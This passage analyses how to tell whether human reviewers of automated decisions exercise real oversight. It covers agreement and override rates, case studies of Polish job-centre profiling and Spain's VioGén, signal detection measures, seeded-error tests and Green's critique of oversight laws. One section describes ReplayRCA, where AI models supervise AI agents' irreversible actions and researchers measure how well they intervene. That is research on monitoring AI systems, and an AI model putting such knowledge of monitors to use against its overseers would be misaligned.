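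The regulators reply that their tests cover more than paperwork. The EDPS contrasts meaningful oversight with "a merely procedural formality". Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens says its guidance is "not a checklist" and that the circumstances of each case are decisive. A Dutch government notice, Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025), says intervention should serve a practical purpose and not be merely symbolic.

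The Uber judgment supports this reply. Uber had protocols, a risk team and a rule that employees must consider other facts, and it still lost against three of the four drivers. But the reply is more convincing as a statement of what the law requires than as a prediction of what organisations will do. Employers now know that the court noticed the lack of examples, so they can prepare some. A few well-documented overrides would show that reviewers sometimes intervene, but not how many errors they miss. None of the statutes discussed here requires reviewers to catch a minimum share of errors.

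Requiring reviewers to document their decisions can discourage the independent judgement that the rules are meant to protect. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens describes a case in which software gives an applicant 9 for leadership based on a cover letter, but the recruiter concludes from an interview that the applicant lacks leadership qualities. The recruiter may doubt herself because she finds her own impression harder to explain than a number. A duty to justify overrides in writing, like the one at the Home Office, would make her even more likely to accept the score.

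Enforcement is also too rare for regulators to discover most rubber stamps themselves. PPC Land cites European Data Protection Board figures showing that the Dutch authority imposed fines in 0.03% of cases between 2018 and 2023. Complaints from the people affected can help, as those of the French Uber drivers did, but a person who receives a signed letter has little reason to suspect that nobody read her file. Nearly two in five Dutch residents also didn't know they had a right to human intervention, according to research the Dutch authority published in April 2026.

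## What does a high agreement rate show?

A regulator who can't watch reviewers at work can still check their records, which usually contain the system's recommendation and the reviewer's decision for each case. The agreement rate is the share of cases in which the two match. A high rate alone is not enough to conclude that reviewers are rubber-stamping or that the system is reliable. A rate of 98% would be a warning sign under Wagner's agency criterion, but an employer could present the same figure as proof that its software works well.

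### The override rate

The override rate, *r*, is the share of cases in which the reviewer departs from the system, so it equals 1 minus the agreement rate. It depends on three quantities:

- *e*, the system's error rate
- *d*, the reviewer's catch rate
- *f*, her false override rate, the share of correct outputs that she overrides

The system gets a share *e* of the cases wrong, and the reviewer overrides a share *d* of those. It gets the remaining 1 − *e* right, and she overrides a share *f* of those. The override rate is the sum:

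*r* = *ed* + (1 − *e*)*f*.

The records contain only the override rate, *r*, which depends on three unknowns: the system's error rate, the share of errors the reviewer catches, and the share of correct decisions the reviewer wrongly overrides. Suppose *r* is 2%. The system may be wrong in 2% of cases, with a reviewer who catches every error, or wrong in 20% of cases, with a reviewer who catches only a tenth of the errors. It may even be perfect, with a reviewer who wrongly overrides 2% of its decisions. Even an auditor who knew that the error rate was 2% couldn't tell where the catch rate fell between 0% and 100%, because false overrides could make up the difference.

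### Four reviewers, 1,000 accounts

Suppose Ruth has had more training and now catches 90% of the platform's errors instead of 75%. She also overturns 0.5% of the sound recommendations. With 20 wrong recommendations among 1,000, she makes about 23 overrides, of which 18 correct an error and 5 introduce one. She also misses 2 errors, so 7 accounts end up with the wrong result.

Her colleague Tom has heard that managers like to see some overrides, so he picks 23 accounts at random and rejects the system's recommendations. Since 2% of the recommendations are wrong, he corrects about half an error on average and overturns 22 or 23 sound ones. Nora distrusts the software and overrides 200 recommendations, 10 of which are wrong.

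| Reviewer | Overrides | Errors caught | Agreement rate | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul | 0 | 0 | 100% | 20 |
| Ruth | 23 | 18 | 97.7% | 7 |
| Tom | 23 | about 0.5 | 97.7% | about 42 |
| Nora | 200 | 10 | 80% | 200 |

Ruth and Tom have the same agreement rate, but Ruth removes about two-thirds of the wrong decisions, while Tom doubles their number. Nora looks the most independent of the four because she overrides most often, but she does the most damage. She would also most easily meet a minimum override rate set by a regulator.

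When a decision has only two possible results, a reviewer reduces the number of wrong decisions only if more than half of her overrides are right. The share is 18 in 23 for Ruth and 1 in 20 for Nora. Nora's work would be defensible only if each error she corrects did more than 19 times as much harm as each one she introduces. With more than two possible results, a reviewer can also override a wrong output and replace it with another wrong one.

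### Other influences on agreement

Easy cases raise the agreement rate even if the reviewer doesn't think about them. Suppose the system recommends keeping 95% of accounts open, and a reviewer who sees neither the files nor the recommendations keeps 95% open at random. The two will agree by chance in 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, of cases. Measures such as Cohen's kappa subtract chance agreement, but they can't show whether the system and the reviewer are both right or both wrong.

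A reviewer may share the system's mistakes because she uses the same records or learned the work from the same examples. Ghanem describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 programs that different people wrote independently to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict, because people with similar training tend to make mistakes on the same difficult parts of a problem. Consulting a second AI model may not help. Ghanem cites Goel and colleagues, who found that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable.

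If developers trained the software on past reviewers' decisions, high agreement may mean it has learned to copy the reviewers. Suppose Ruth has for years mistaken a harmless slang word for a threat and closed the accounts of people who used it. Software trained on her decisions will propose the same closures, and she will sincerely agree with them. If the platform then uses her approvals as new training data, agreement can keep rising while accuracy stays the same or falls.

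Anchoring on the displayed answer can also raise agreement. Suppose Ruth would agree with the system on 50 of 100 borderline accounts if she judged them without seeing its recommendations, but agrees on 80 when she sees them first. The records can't show the 30 cases in which the display changed her mind, or whether the change was for the better. The platform could find out only by having her judge some cases blind.

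Finally, the agreement rate depends on which cases reach the reviewer. Suppose the platform settles 900 accounts automatically and sends Ruth the 100 with the least certain results, including 15 of the 20 errors. With the same catch rate and false override rate as before, she overrides about 14 of them, and her agreement rate falls to 86%. If the platform calculates the rate over all 1,000 accounts, it can report 98.6% instead, so an auditor has to ask which accounts the rate includes.

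### Polish job centres

In 2014 Poland's public employment service began using a scoring system to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, the system used 24 data points, and the clerk could accept or refuse the result. In some early statistics, clerks overrode just under 1 result in 100.

This figure does limit the catch rate, which can't be larger than *r*/*e* because *ed* can't be larger than *r*. If the system put 10% of people in the wrong profile, clerks corrected fewer than a tenth of those errors, but if it put 1% in the wrong profile, they may have corrected nearly all of them. We can't tell from the override rate which was the case, and outsiders could not easily find out. *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?*, a meta-analysis of the Polish algorithm by Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and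 Zieleńska, notes that restricted access to such algorithms makes their credibility difficult to assess.

Working conditions are better evidence of nominal review. AlgorithmWatch reports that clerks mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail and feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, says the rules made it difficult to change a person's category. In an official evaluation, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. It is hard to believe that the same offices agreed with 99% of the results on their merits. However, a clerk could consider a profile correct and still find it useless, since job centres had little to offer people in the third category.

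The national figure also combines very different practices. In many offices the computer effectively decided, while in others its result was one part of a broader assessment. Clerks may have changed some results to suit the applicant, so an override wasn't necessarily a correction. Clerks could also influence the result before it appeared, because they had to match an applicant's answer about the main obstacle to finding work with one of 22 predefined options. A clerk who chose between two plausible options helped determine the profile, but if she then accepted it, the records would show only agreement.

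### VioGén

Spanish police use VioGén to estimate the risk that a man will attack his current or former partner again after she has reported him. An officer marks a list of risk indicators as present or absent, and the software assigns one of five risk levels, which determines how much protection the woman receives. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, cites a 2014 study in which officers kept the automatic level in 95% of cases. Eticas infers that officers "are delegating their agency onto the system".

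The percentage doesn't support that conclusion by itself. Under the rules Eticas describes, officers could raise the level but not lower it. If the same rule applied at the time of the 2014 study, an officer who thought a level was too high had to leave it unchanged, and the study counted her as agreeing. The other 5% would then include only cases where officers raised the level.

Officers also supply the answers the software uses to calculate the level. *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja*, an Interior Ministry book about VioGén, puts the consistency between different people who fill in the form at 0.734, where 1 would be perfect. An officer who takes a threat seriously may therefore raise the level through her answers and have no reason to change it afterwards.

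Officers may also have had little reason to intervene in many of the cases. According to Eticas, about 94% of active cases in 2015 were at the two lowest risk levels. The ministry's book explains that when repeat violence is rare, a low-risk result is usually right.

The few low ratings that are wrong can still be fatal. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) describes a leaked judicial document about 15 women who were killed in 2014 after reporting their attackers. Fourteen of them had a low or non-specific risk rating. About the same share of all active cases had such ratings a year later, so this figure alone doesn't establish that officers failed to correct the software. Women with higher ratings also received more protection, which may have prevented some killings. Estimating the share of understated ratings that officers corrected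 requires knowing how often the software understated the risk and how often officers then raised the rating.

The 95% figure also predates the current version of VioGén. Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2025) introduced that version and a new protocol, with effect from 30 June 2025, so the figure can't show how officers use the system now.

### When the rate is informative

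An override rate of zero is strong evidence of nominal review if an independent source, such as an audit or successful appeals, shows that the system makes errors. If *e* is above zero and *r* is zero, then *d* must be zero. But the evidence is weaker when there are few cases. A reviewer as good as Ruth would make no overrides in about 31% of batches of 50 accounts, because many small batches contain no errors. She would make none in only about 1% of batches of 200, and almost never in a batch of 1,000. Even with many cases, an override rate of zero doesn't show which of the conditions for effective review is missing.

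The timing of a sudden change in the rate can also point to its cause. If overrides fall by three-quarters in the week a manager introduces a new target, and neither the software nor the mix of cases has changed, the target is the likely cause. Eticas cites an observation from 2020 that police officers relied more on VioGén's automatic result when the pandemic increased their workload. This is consistent with weaker review, but lockdowns may also have changed which cases women reported. A gradual rise in agreement is harder to interpret, since the software may be improving or the reviewers may be checking less. Kasneci and Kasneci use the term calibration debt for a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much they should.

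An agreement rate that stays the same can be just as informative. Suppose a faulty update raises the platform's error rate from 2% to 10%. Ruth's overrides should rise from 23 to about 95 per 1,000 accounts, even if nobody has told her about the fault. Tom will still make 23 and Paul none. An auditor who knows the date of the update can then distinguish Ruth from Tom, whose agreement rates were the same before it.

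Large differences between reviewers are informative if the reviewers had the same cases, or if the organisation assigned cases at random. If Paul overrides none of 1,000 recommendations, Ruth 23 and Nora 200, at least two of them are making many mistakes, although the numbers don't show which. A smaller gap, such as 23 against 30, could easily be due to chance when the reviewers had different cases. Without comparable cases, even a large gap may only mean that one reviewer gets the difficult files. The AI Incident Database carries a warning that women may receive different VioGén scores depending on who files their case if officers have no clear instructions on when to intervene.

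Reviewers with similar agreement rates can still disagree about which cases to override. Ruth and Tom each override 23 accounts, but on average they will have less than one in common. An auditor should therefore compare which cases reviewers override as well as how many. The same comparison applies to people who approve the actions of AI agents.

### Review times

Review times have many of the same problems. A seven-second decision may be a rubber stamp, or it may concern an account whose only post is an obvious advertisement for counterfeit watches. An experienced reviewer can be faster than a new one without being less careful. The logged times may also not match how people work. If Ruth reads ten files in a row and then enters ten decisions, the log may show one long review and nine that took a second each. If she has to explain each override in writing, her overrides will take longer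 than her confirmations even if she thought equally hard about both.

A review time too short for the work is the equivalent of zero overrides. A reviewer who takes 30 seconds to decide a case that requires her to hear a 20-minute recording has not listened to it, unless she heard it earlier. A sudden drop in review times after a new target deserves the same investigation as a sudden drop in overrides. Comparisons between reviewers again require comparable cases.

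Checking whether review time varies with the case also helps. Ruth needs longer for an account with 300 posts than for one with three, and even longer when the posts are ambiguous. Paul spends about the same time on every account because he reads only the recommendation. But if he learns that the platform monitors his review times, he can wait longest on the biggest files and still catch none of the 20 errors.

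## How can a reviewer's effect on decisions be measured?

To measure a reviewer's effect, an organisation has to compare the outcomes of her decisions with those the system would have produced alone. Ordinary records don't show which decisions were right, so someone has to establish the right answer for some cases or set up cases with known answers.

### Three outcomes for each case

Each case has three possible outcomes: the system's decision alone, the person's decision without the system, and the person's decision after seeing the system's recommendation. Suppose the platform's software would close the museum's account because of its wartime posters, while Ruth, deciding alone, would keep it open. If Ruth sees the software's recommendation first, however, she looks for signs of extremism, thinks she has found some, and confirms the closure.

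Ruth's review didn't change the system's decision, but she would have corrected the error if she had judged the account without seeing the recommendation. Nobody can cleanly observe the outcomes of the system alone, Ruth alone and the two together for the same case, because Ruth can't judge an account afresh once she has judged it. Researchers therefore usually compare averages over many cases. The outcome under the system alone is the easiest to obtain because the software logs its recommendations.

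Gaube and colleagues assess oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They describe three increasingly demanding ways to achieve this. In handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. In error detection, the person identifies bad outputs and decides whether to override them. In synergy, the person intervenes when the system errs and relies on it otherwise, well enough that the two together do better than either alone.

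A reviewer's measured effect depends on the comparison chosen. If the software alone gets 20 of 1,000 accounts wrong, Ruth alone gets 60 wrong, and the two together get 30 wrong, the vendor can say that the software halves Ruth's errors, and a critic can say that the platform would make fewer errors without her.

### The net effect of review

The counterfactual effect is the difference between the outcomes with the reviewer and the outcomes under the system alone. Expressed as the average benefit per case, after subtracting the cost of review, it is

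*e·d·b* − (1 − *e*)*·f·c* − *k*.

As before, *e* is the system's error rate, *d* is the reviewer's catch rate and *f* is her false override rate. Correcting an error avoids a loss of *b*, overturning a correct output causes a loss of *c*, and reviewing one case costs *k*. The first term is the gain from her corrections, and the second is the loss from her mistakes.

The system is wrong in 2% of cases. Ruth catches 90% of these errors and overturns 0.5% of the sound recommendations. If every wrong decision counts as a loss of 1 and review is free, she prevents a net 0.018 − 0.0049 = 0.0131 errors per account, or about 13 per 1,000. Paul has no net effect. Tom, who overrides at random, adds about 22 errors per 1,000 accounts, and Nora adds 180.

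The result can change once the cost of review is included. If every wrong decision costs €100 and Ruth's time costs €1 per account, she saves €1.80 per account by correcting the system's errors and loses €0.49 by introducing her own. After the cost of her time, the net benefit is €0.31. If the developers then halve the system's error rate to 1%, her review loses about €0.60 per account, although she works as well as before.

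The loss *b* must also be an average over only the errors she catches. If she catches 18 errors about harmless spam but misses two that let fraudsters empty people's savings, counting errors greatly overstates the harm she prevents.

An experiment with doctors shows why it helps to make both comparisons. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 physicians and final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. An AI system recommended a classification for each. Its accuracy fell from 90% in the first ten recordings to 60%, 50% and finally 0%.

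In the first block, participants got 81% right, almost 9 percentage points less than the system alone, so they must have overridden at least 9% of its correct recommendations. In the last block, they got 58% right. Every recommendation in that block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so this was also their catch rate.

Schlicker and colleagues propose two criteria for success: people and system together should do better than the system alone, or at least no worse than people without it. Once the system began to fail, participants did better than the system but worse than the participants who had judged the same recordings before seeing its advice, so they met only the first criterion. The blocks always came in the same order, and in the last one the sound and the picture didn't match, so the fall in accuracy can't be attributed to the wrong recommendations alone.

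Participants' own impressions would have been a poor substitute for these measurements. Only 12.5% reported that the system had become less reliable, and only 37.5% did when asked explicitly about changes.

### Sensitivity and readiness to intervene

A reviewer can miss errors because she can't recognise them or because she is reluctant to act on her doubts. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) separates the two with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study judgements based on uncertain evidence. Sensitivity is how well the reviewer distinguishes errors from correct outputs, and response bias is her tendency to report an error given the evidence she perceives.

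Imagine that reading a file gives a reviewer a feeling of doubt that can be placed on a numerical scale. Sound recommendations produce an average doubt of 0 and wrong ones an average of 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. She overrides whenever her doubt exceeds some threshold. The distance between the averages is her sensitivity, and the threshold reflects her readiness to intervene. With 20 wrong recommendations among 1,000, three thresholds give these average results:

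| Threshold for overriding | Errors caught | Sound recommendations overturned | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.8 | 155.5 | 158.7 |
| 2 | 10.0 | 22.3 | 32.3 |
| 3 | 3.2 | 1.3 | 18.1 |

The reviewer's ability is the same in every row. Because errors are rare, even moderate suspicion is usually mistaken, and only the strictest of the three thresholds brings the number of errors below the original 20. That threshold is close to the best possible if a missed error and a false override do equal harm. If a missed error did 49 times as much harm as a false override, a threshold of 1 would be best. A low catch rate can therefore be a sensible response to rare errors.

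In the standard model, sensitivity equals *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false override rate), where *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations. This gives about 3.9 for Ruth, 0.9 for Nora and 0 for Tom. Nora can tell good recommendations from bad ones to some extent, but she overrides far too readily for her ability. Paul's sensitivity is unknown because he never opens the accounts or overrides anything.

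The choice of remedy depends on whether the problem is low sensitivity or a high threshold. Better information or training can raise sensitivity. If the threshold is high, it may be more useful to remove an obstacle, such as a requirement that staff explain in writing when they reject a recommendation but not when they accept one. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that evaluations based on accuracy and agreement can't show whether a system's design has shifted its users' threshold.

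All this assumes that people agree on what counts as an error. Langer and colleagues also apply their account to unfair outputs, but note that someone must first choose a standard of fairness. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) discusses recruitment software that selects three of ten women and four of ten men for interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which the software's provider may treat as evidence of unfairness. The employer's overseer may have discretion to disagree. If she does, and leaves the selection unchanged, she has missed an error only by the provider's standard.

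### The reviewer's share in the outcome

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measure how much of an outcome comes from the person. They use information theory, which measures uncertainty as entropy, in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a result that is certain has an entropy of 0. The person's share is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the machine's contribution is known, divided by the total uncertainty:

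*H*(*Z* | *Y*) / *H*(*Z*),

where *Z* is the outcome and *Y* is what the machine contributes.

Suppose the software proposes closing 200 of the 1,000 accounts, and that each reviewer is as likely to override a "close" recommendation as a "keep" one. Paul's share is zero, because anyone who knows the recommendation also knows the outcome. With Ruth, the final decision has an entropy of about 0.75 bits, of which about 0.16 bits remain once the recommendation is known, so her share is about 21%.

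Tom makes the same number of overrides, so his share is also 21%, although he doubles the number of errors. Nora's share is about 80%. The model measures influence, whether or not it improves decisions. Even a modest share can matter a great deal, since Ruth's overrides remove about two-thirds of the errors.

Douer and Meyer conclude that the human share is often low even when a person performs major functions, and that policies of keeping a human in the loop are therefore misleading. They demonstrate the model on autonomous weapons. Even when a person has full authority, her actions may barely affect how likely each outcome is.

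But even a good reviewer can have a low share. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) explains that a person with an automated aid does best by using two thresholds, one for each possible output. She should need less evidence to conclude that something is wrong when the system has raised an alarm than when it hasn't. The more accurate the aid, the more an ideal reviewer will follow it, which lowers her share.

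Douer and Meyer's measure is an average over future cases. An older measure defines a person's responsibility for a single past event as 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the smallest number of other changes that would have made the person's action decisive. If three reviewers vote unanimously to close an account and a majority is enough, one other vote would have to change to make any reviewer's vote decisive, so each reviewer's responsibility is 1/2. Douer and Meyer consider the older measure unsuitable for designing systems because it treats events as certain and covers only past ones.

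Their model requires accurate information about how the person and the machine behave, assumes that neither changes, and ignores timing. A later application, *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019), describes itself as an initial step and a proof of concept. The model is useful for comparing designs, but it is too early to use a 21% share to decide how much blame a particular reviewer deserves.

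### Hiding the recommendation

An organisation can show reviewers the system's recommendation in a random half of the cases and hide it in the other half. Random assignment makes the two halves comparable on average, so a difference in decisions is evidence that the recommendation influences reviewers. If the right answers are also known, the organisation can tell whether people decide better with the system than without it. To learn what a reviewer adds to the system, the organisation also has to compare her decisions with the logged recommendations.

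Decisions in the half without recommendations don't quite show how reviewers would decide if the system had never existed, because long use of it may have changed how they judge cases. If the system helps, people whose cases are in that half may also receive worse decisions, which limits how long the experiment should run.

Schlicker and colleagues used a variant in which half of the participants recorded a judgement before they saw the recommendation and could then revise it. This shows what a person thought independently and whether the system changed her mind, but it doesn't guarantee that she will keep to her first judgement. It also didn't improve the final decisions. In the last block, participants who had judged first got 52% correct, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation at the start.

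### Blind double review

In blind double review, two people decide the same case. The second sees neither the first person's decision nor the system's recommendation, and a third person examines any cases where they disagree. This can uncover errors even when no one knows the right answers beforehand.

It also allows a rough estimate of the errors that both reviewers missed. Suppose Ruth finds 18 real errors in a batch, a second reviewer finds 10, and 9 appear on both lists. Ruth found 90% of the errors on the second reviewer's list, which is a sample of all the errors. If she also found 90% of the total, there are 18 × 10/9 = 20 errors in the batch. The platform can then estimate that Ruth missed about two errors, one of which the second reviewer also missed.

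The estimate is reliable only if the reviewers miss errors independently. If they miss the same hard errors, as people with similar training tend to, the estimated total number of errors is too low and both reviewers look better than they are. Checking a sample of the cases on which they agree can reveal some of these errors if the checker has better evidence than the reviewers had.

### Seeded errors

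Seeding errors is the most direct way to measure the share of errors a reviewer catches, because the platform knows which proposals it made wrong. The platform must make sure that a seeded proposal to close an account can never take effect.

Airports have done something similar for many years with threat image projection, in which software adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag. Airports typically do this for 1% to 4% of bags. If the screener suspects a prohibited item, she presses a button and learns immediately whether it was a projection. EU rules require additional training for screeners whose hit rate is below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise staff according to their results.

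Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1,199,838 projections shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They first asked how many projections they needed to compare screeners. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people instead of chance. It reached 0.7, the usual minimum for a first indication, after about 100 projections per screener if the images were difficult enough to keep the average hit rate below 90%.

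Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, and ideally above 0.9, when a result has consequences for an individual. By the standard formula they tested, which relates reliability to test length, a test would need about 170 projections to reach 0.8 and 390 to reach 0.9. At this airport, where 2.9% of bags received a projection, a screener would have to examine more than 13,000 bags to see 390. Small tests are therefore weak evidence. If Ruth catches 18 of 20 seeded errors, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%.

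Screeners' results on projections also predicted their results in about 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. These tests are closer to a real attack than projections are. This is better evidence than that of an earlier study, which found a correlation of 0.31 in one data set and none in another.

Seeded errors have several limitations:

- They may look artificial. In Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, screeners rated 24% of a sample of projected images as showing artefacts. A reviewer who learns to recognise the test may catch the seeded cases and miss real ones.
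- They can be easier than the system's own mistakes, which is why Ghanem compares the reviewer's miss rates on the two.
- On their own, they measure only the catch rate. Someone who rejected every recommendation would score 100%, so the test also needs recommendations that are known to be correct.
- They change the work they measure. People are worse at finding things that rarely occur, and projections make threats more common and give screeners feedback. This may help them stay alert, but it means that their hit rate could be lower without the projections.

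Average hit rates can also hide changes during a shift. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss centre for aviation security research, describes a study of projection data in which the hit rate dropped by 2% after ten minutes of heavy work and then declined faster. An organisation that seeds errors only in the morning would overestimate how many errors its reviewers catch in the afternoon.

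### Replaying recorded cases

Another method is to return to a recorded case and try a different decision. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) does this with AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out a series of actions. The agents' supervisors are also AI models, so the results don't measure human oversight, but the method addresses problems that also arise with human reviewers.

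The agents handle refunds, orders and stock for a simulated online shop. A supervisor watches a recorded run, sees each irreversible action, such as a refund, before it takes effect, and can replace one action per run. The researchers then restore the simulation to that moment and let the agent continue five times with the replacement and five times with its original action. The difference in success rates is the effect of the intervention. They subtract 5 points for each intervention. The net-effect formula similarly subtracts *k* for review, but it does so for every case reviewed.

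The comparison with the original action is essential because an agent may succeed on a second attempt without help. When the researchers restarted failed runs at random points with the agent's own action, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. Without this control, the researchers would have credited the supervisor with those successes.

The experiment also included runs that would have succeeded, and supervisors didn't know which were which. The best supervisor, Gemini 3.8 Flash, intervened in 59 of 62 failing runs and 2 of 25 successful ones, for a net score of 29.1 points. GPT-6.1 Sol improved the success rate by 45.2 points when it knew that a run had failed and could study all of it, but by only 30.6 points when it supervised the same runs live. The other three models compared showed no clear gap. The result is still a reason for caution about audits in which people already know that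 a decision was wrong, because the mistake may be easier to find then than during live review.

Replay is harder outside a simulation. A hospital can show doctors an old scan with a different recommendation, because the patient's diagnosis doesn't depend on what the doctors now decide, but a bank can't find out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan.

### The reviewer who rightly changes nothing

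When every recommendation in a batch is correct, comparing final outputs shows no benefit from Ruth's review. The formula even gives her a negative score when *e* is zero, because she can add only her cost and an occasional false override. Yet she would have caught most of the errors if there had been any.

Baum and Laux explain the difficulty by distinguishing a particular output from the outputs that a process could have produced. A reviewer who watches without intervening affects only the possible outputs. No amount of data about sound decisions can reveal that effect.

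A test therefore has to include both correct and incorrect recommendations. If the platform gives Ruth and Paul the same 1,000 correct recommendations, it learns only how often each wrongly overrides them. If it replaces 100 of them with incorrect ones, Ruth should override about 90 of those and Paul none. The reviewers must not know when the test takes place, because Paul could read the files just for that week.

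The rate of seeded errors shouldn't be mistaken for the system's real error rate. The test estimates *d* and *f*, and the platform can then calculate the net effect for different values of *e*. At the costs assumed above, Ruth's review loses about €1.50 per account when the software makes no errors and gains about €7.55 if a fault makes it wrong 10% of the time. Whether to employ her depends on how likely such a fault is and how quickly someone else would discover it. Baum and Laux acknowledge that measurement can't settle how much protection is enough, since there is no ground truth for "safe enough".

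The calculation assumes that the reviewer catches the same share of errors however common they are. The airport research gives reason to doubt this, so to measure how she performs when errors are rare, a platform has to seed them rarely and wait longer for a result.

### Four grades of effect

The tests make it possible to distinguish four grades of effect. The table is a summary of the distinctions above, not a published scale.

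| Grade | Evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer cannot change outcomes | Her overrides have no effect when someone traces them | A program reverses Ruth's rejections overnight |
| The reviewer can change outcomes but does not | She overrides none of the seeded errors | Paul |
| The reviewer changes outcomes without improving them | Her net effect is zero or negative | Tom and Nora |
| The reviewer improves outcomes | Her net effect is positive | Ruth |

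Reviewers who cannot or do not change outcomes provide only nominal oversight. Those who change outcomes without improving them include both Tom, who ignores the cases, and conscientious reviewers who are less accurate than the system.

A grade describes how a reviewer performs with a particular system and set of cases. Ruth would introduce more errors than she corrected with a system that was wrong in fewer than about 0.55% of cases. Each group of cases also needs separate results, because an overall average could hide a group for which she changes nothing, such as accounts in a language she can't read.

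### Dignity, reasons and accountability

These measures mostly concern correcting errors. Sterz and colleagues define effective oversight with a similar focus, but accept that other definitions could concentrate on accountability or human autonomy. The net-effect formula ranks Helen below Paul because her telephone calls cost money and correct no errors, even though they give 200 people a hearing.

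The formula also doesn't measure whether reviewers give their real reasons. Two reviewers can correct the same 18 errors while one explains her decisions truthfully and the other invents explanations. In principle, the platform could count an invented explanation as a loss, but it would have to decide how many wrongful closures are as bad as one invented explanation.

Douer and Meyer's model comes closer to measuring accountability, but it measures only causal responsibility, which they distinguish from assigned duties, legal liability and moral responsibility. For example, Paul and a reviewer whose rejections never take effect both have a causal share of zero, but only Paul is to blame for the errors that remain.

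Other purposes need different evidence. To check whether people receive real reasons, the platform could ask a sample of former account holders why they lost their accounts and compare their answers with the files. To check whether they receive a hearing, it could count how many spoke to someone before the decision, and how many spoke to someone with the power to change it.

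## Do reviewers improve automated decisions?

Legislators who require human review rarely cite measurements of what it achieves. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by automated means, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and 7 call for "meaningful" human input. The documents that cite research mostly warn that people rely too much on algorithms. The counts don't show how common each approach is worldwide, because Green found the documents through searches, news stories and academic articles, and included ten on American risk-assessment tools because those tools are controversial.

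Green argues that people can't reliably provide the oversight these policies require. Green also argues that requiring it therefore makes faulty algorithms seem safe, and moves the blame for their mistakes from the leaders and vendors who chose them to the staff who use them.

### False security and misplaced blame

Green illustrates the second charge with a wrongful arrest in Detroit, where police relied on a facial recognition match that was clearly incorrect. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the three companies that produced the system also blamed its users. The officers could have checked more carefully, but the chief admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green considers the chief and the companies more responsible than the officers because they put such a system into use.

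His other main example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a reoffending score called COMPAS when sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory because a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences.

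The second charge depends partly on the first, because the public's confidence in reviewers would be largely justified if they caught most errors. Green replies that even reliable reviewers would let leaders and vendors escape responsibility for choosing a bad system. His evidence for this is individual cases and official statements. He doesn't compare agencies that are required to have reviewers with agencies that aren't, so the size of the effect is unknown. Researchers have tested the first charge much more thoroughly.

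### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

According to Green, people fail as overseers both by following an algorithm when it is wrong and by overriding it when it is right. Much of the evidence he cites is old. For the first failure, he relies partly on work that the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues published in 1999. People make omission errors when they fail to act because the system gave no alert, and commission errors when they follow wrong advice despite evidence against it. Automation may therefore replace some mistakes with others instead of reducing the total. Green adds that training and explicit instructions to check the system don't eliminate automation bias.

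These findings may not apply to every kind of decision. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) points out that much of the research on automation bias concerns cockpits, medical diagnosis and industrial control, where a person could in principle find the right answer. Predicting whether a defendant will return to court is different, because nobody can know the answer yet. In forecasting tasks, researchers have more often found algorithm aversion, in which people stop using an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it is more accurate than they are.

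In online experiments published in 2019, Green and Chen studied how people use an algorithm's advice when making predictions. Green reports that the advice could make people's predictions more accurate, but that people were usually wrong when they departed from it. Participants had trouble judging how accurate the algorithm was, and they showed racial bias in how they used its advice. In simulated pretrial and sentencing decisions, several research teams, including Green and Chen, found that a risk score led people to give more weight to risk and less to other considerations. These experiments are good evidence that access to a score and freedom to reject it aren't enough for effective oversight, but weaker evidence about professionals, who may know more about a case than an online participant can.

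Green also cites evidence from real workplaces. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges frequently rejected algorithms' recommendations to release defendants before trial, and in several places treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. A higher detention rate doesn't by itself show that the overrides were mistakes, since a judge may know something the score leaves out, but the racial difference is harder to defend. Judges in Kentucky overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones, according to a 2019 working paper by Albright that De-Arteaga and colleagues describe.

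### Faulty scores in Allegheny County

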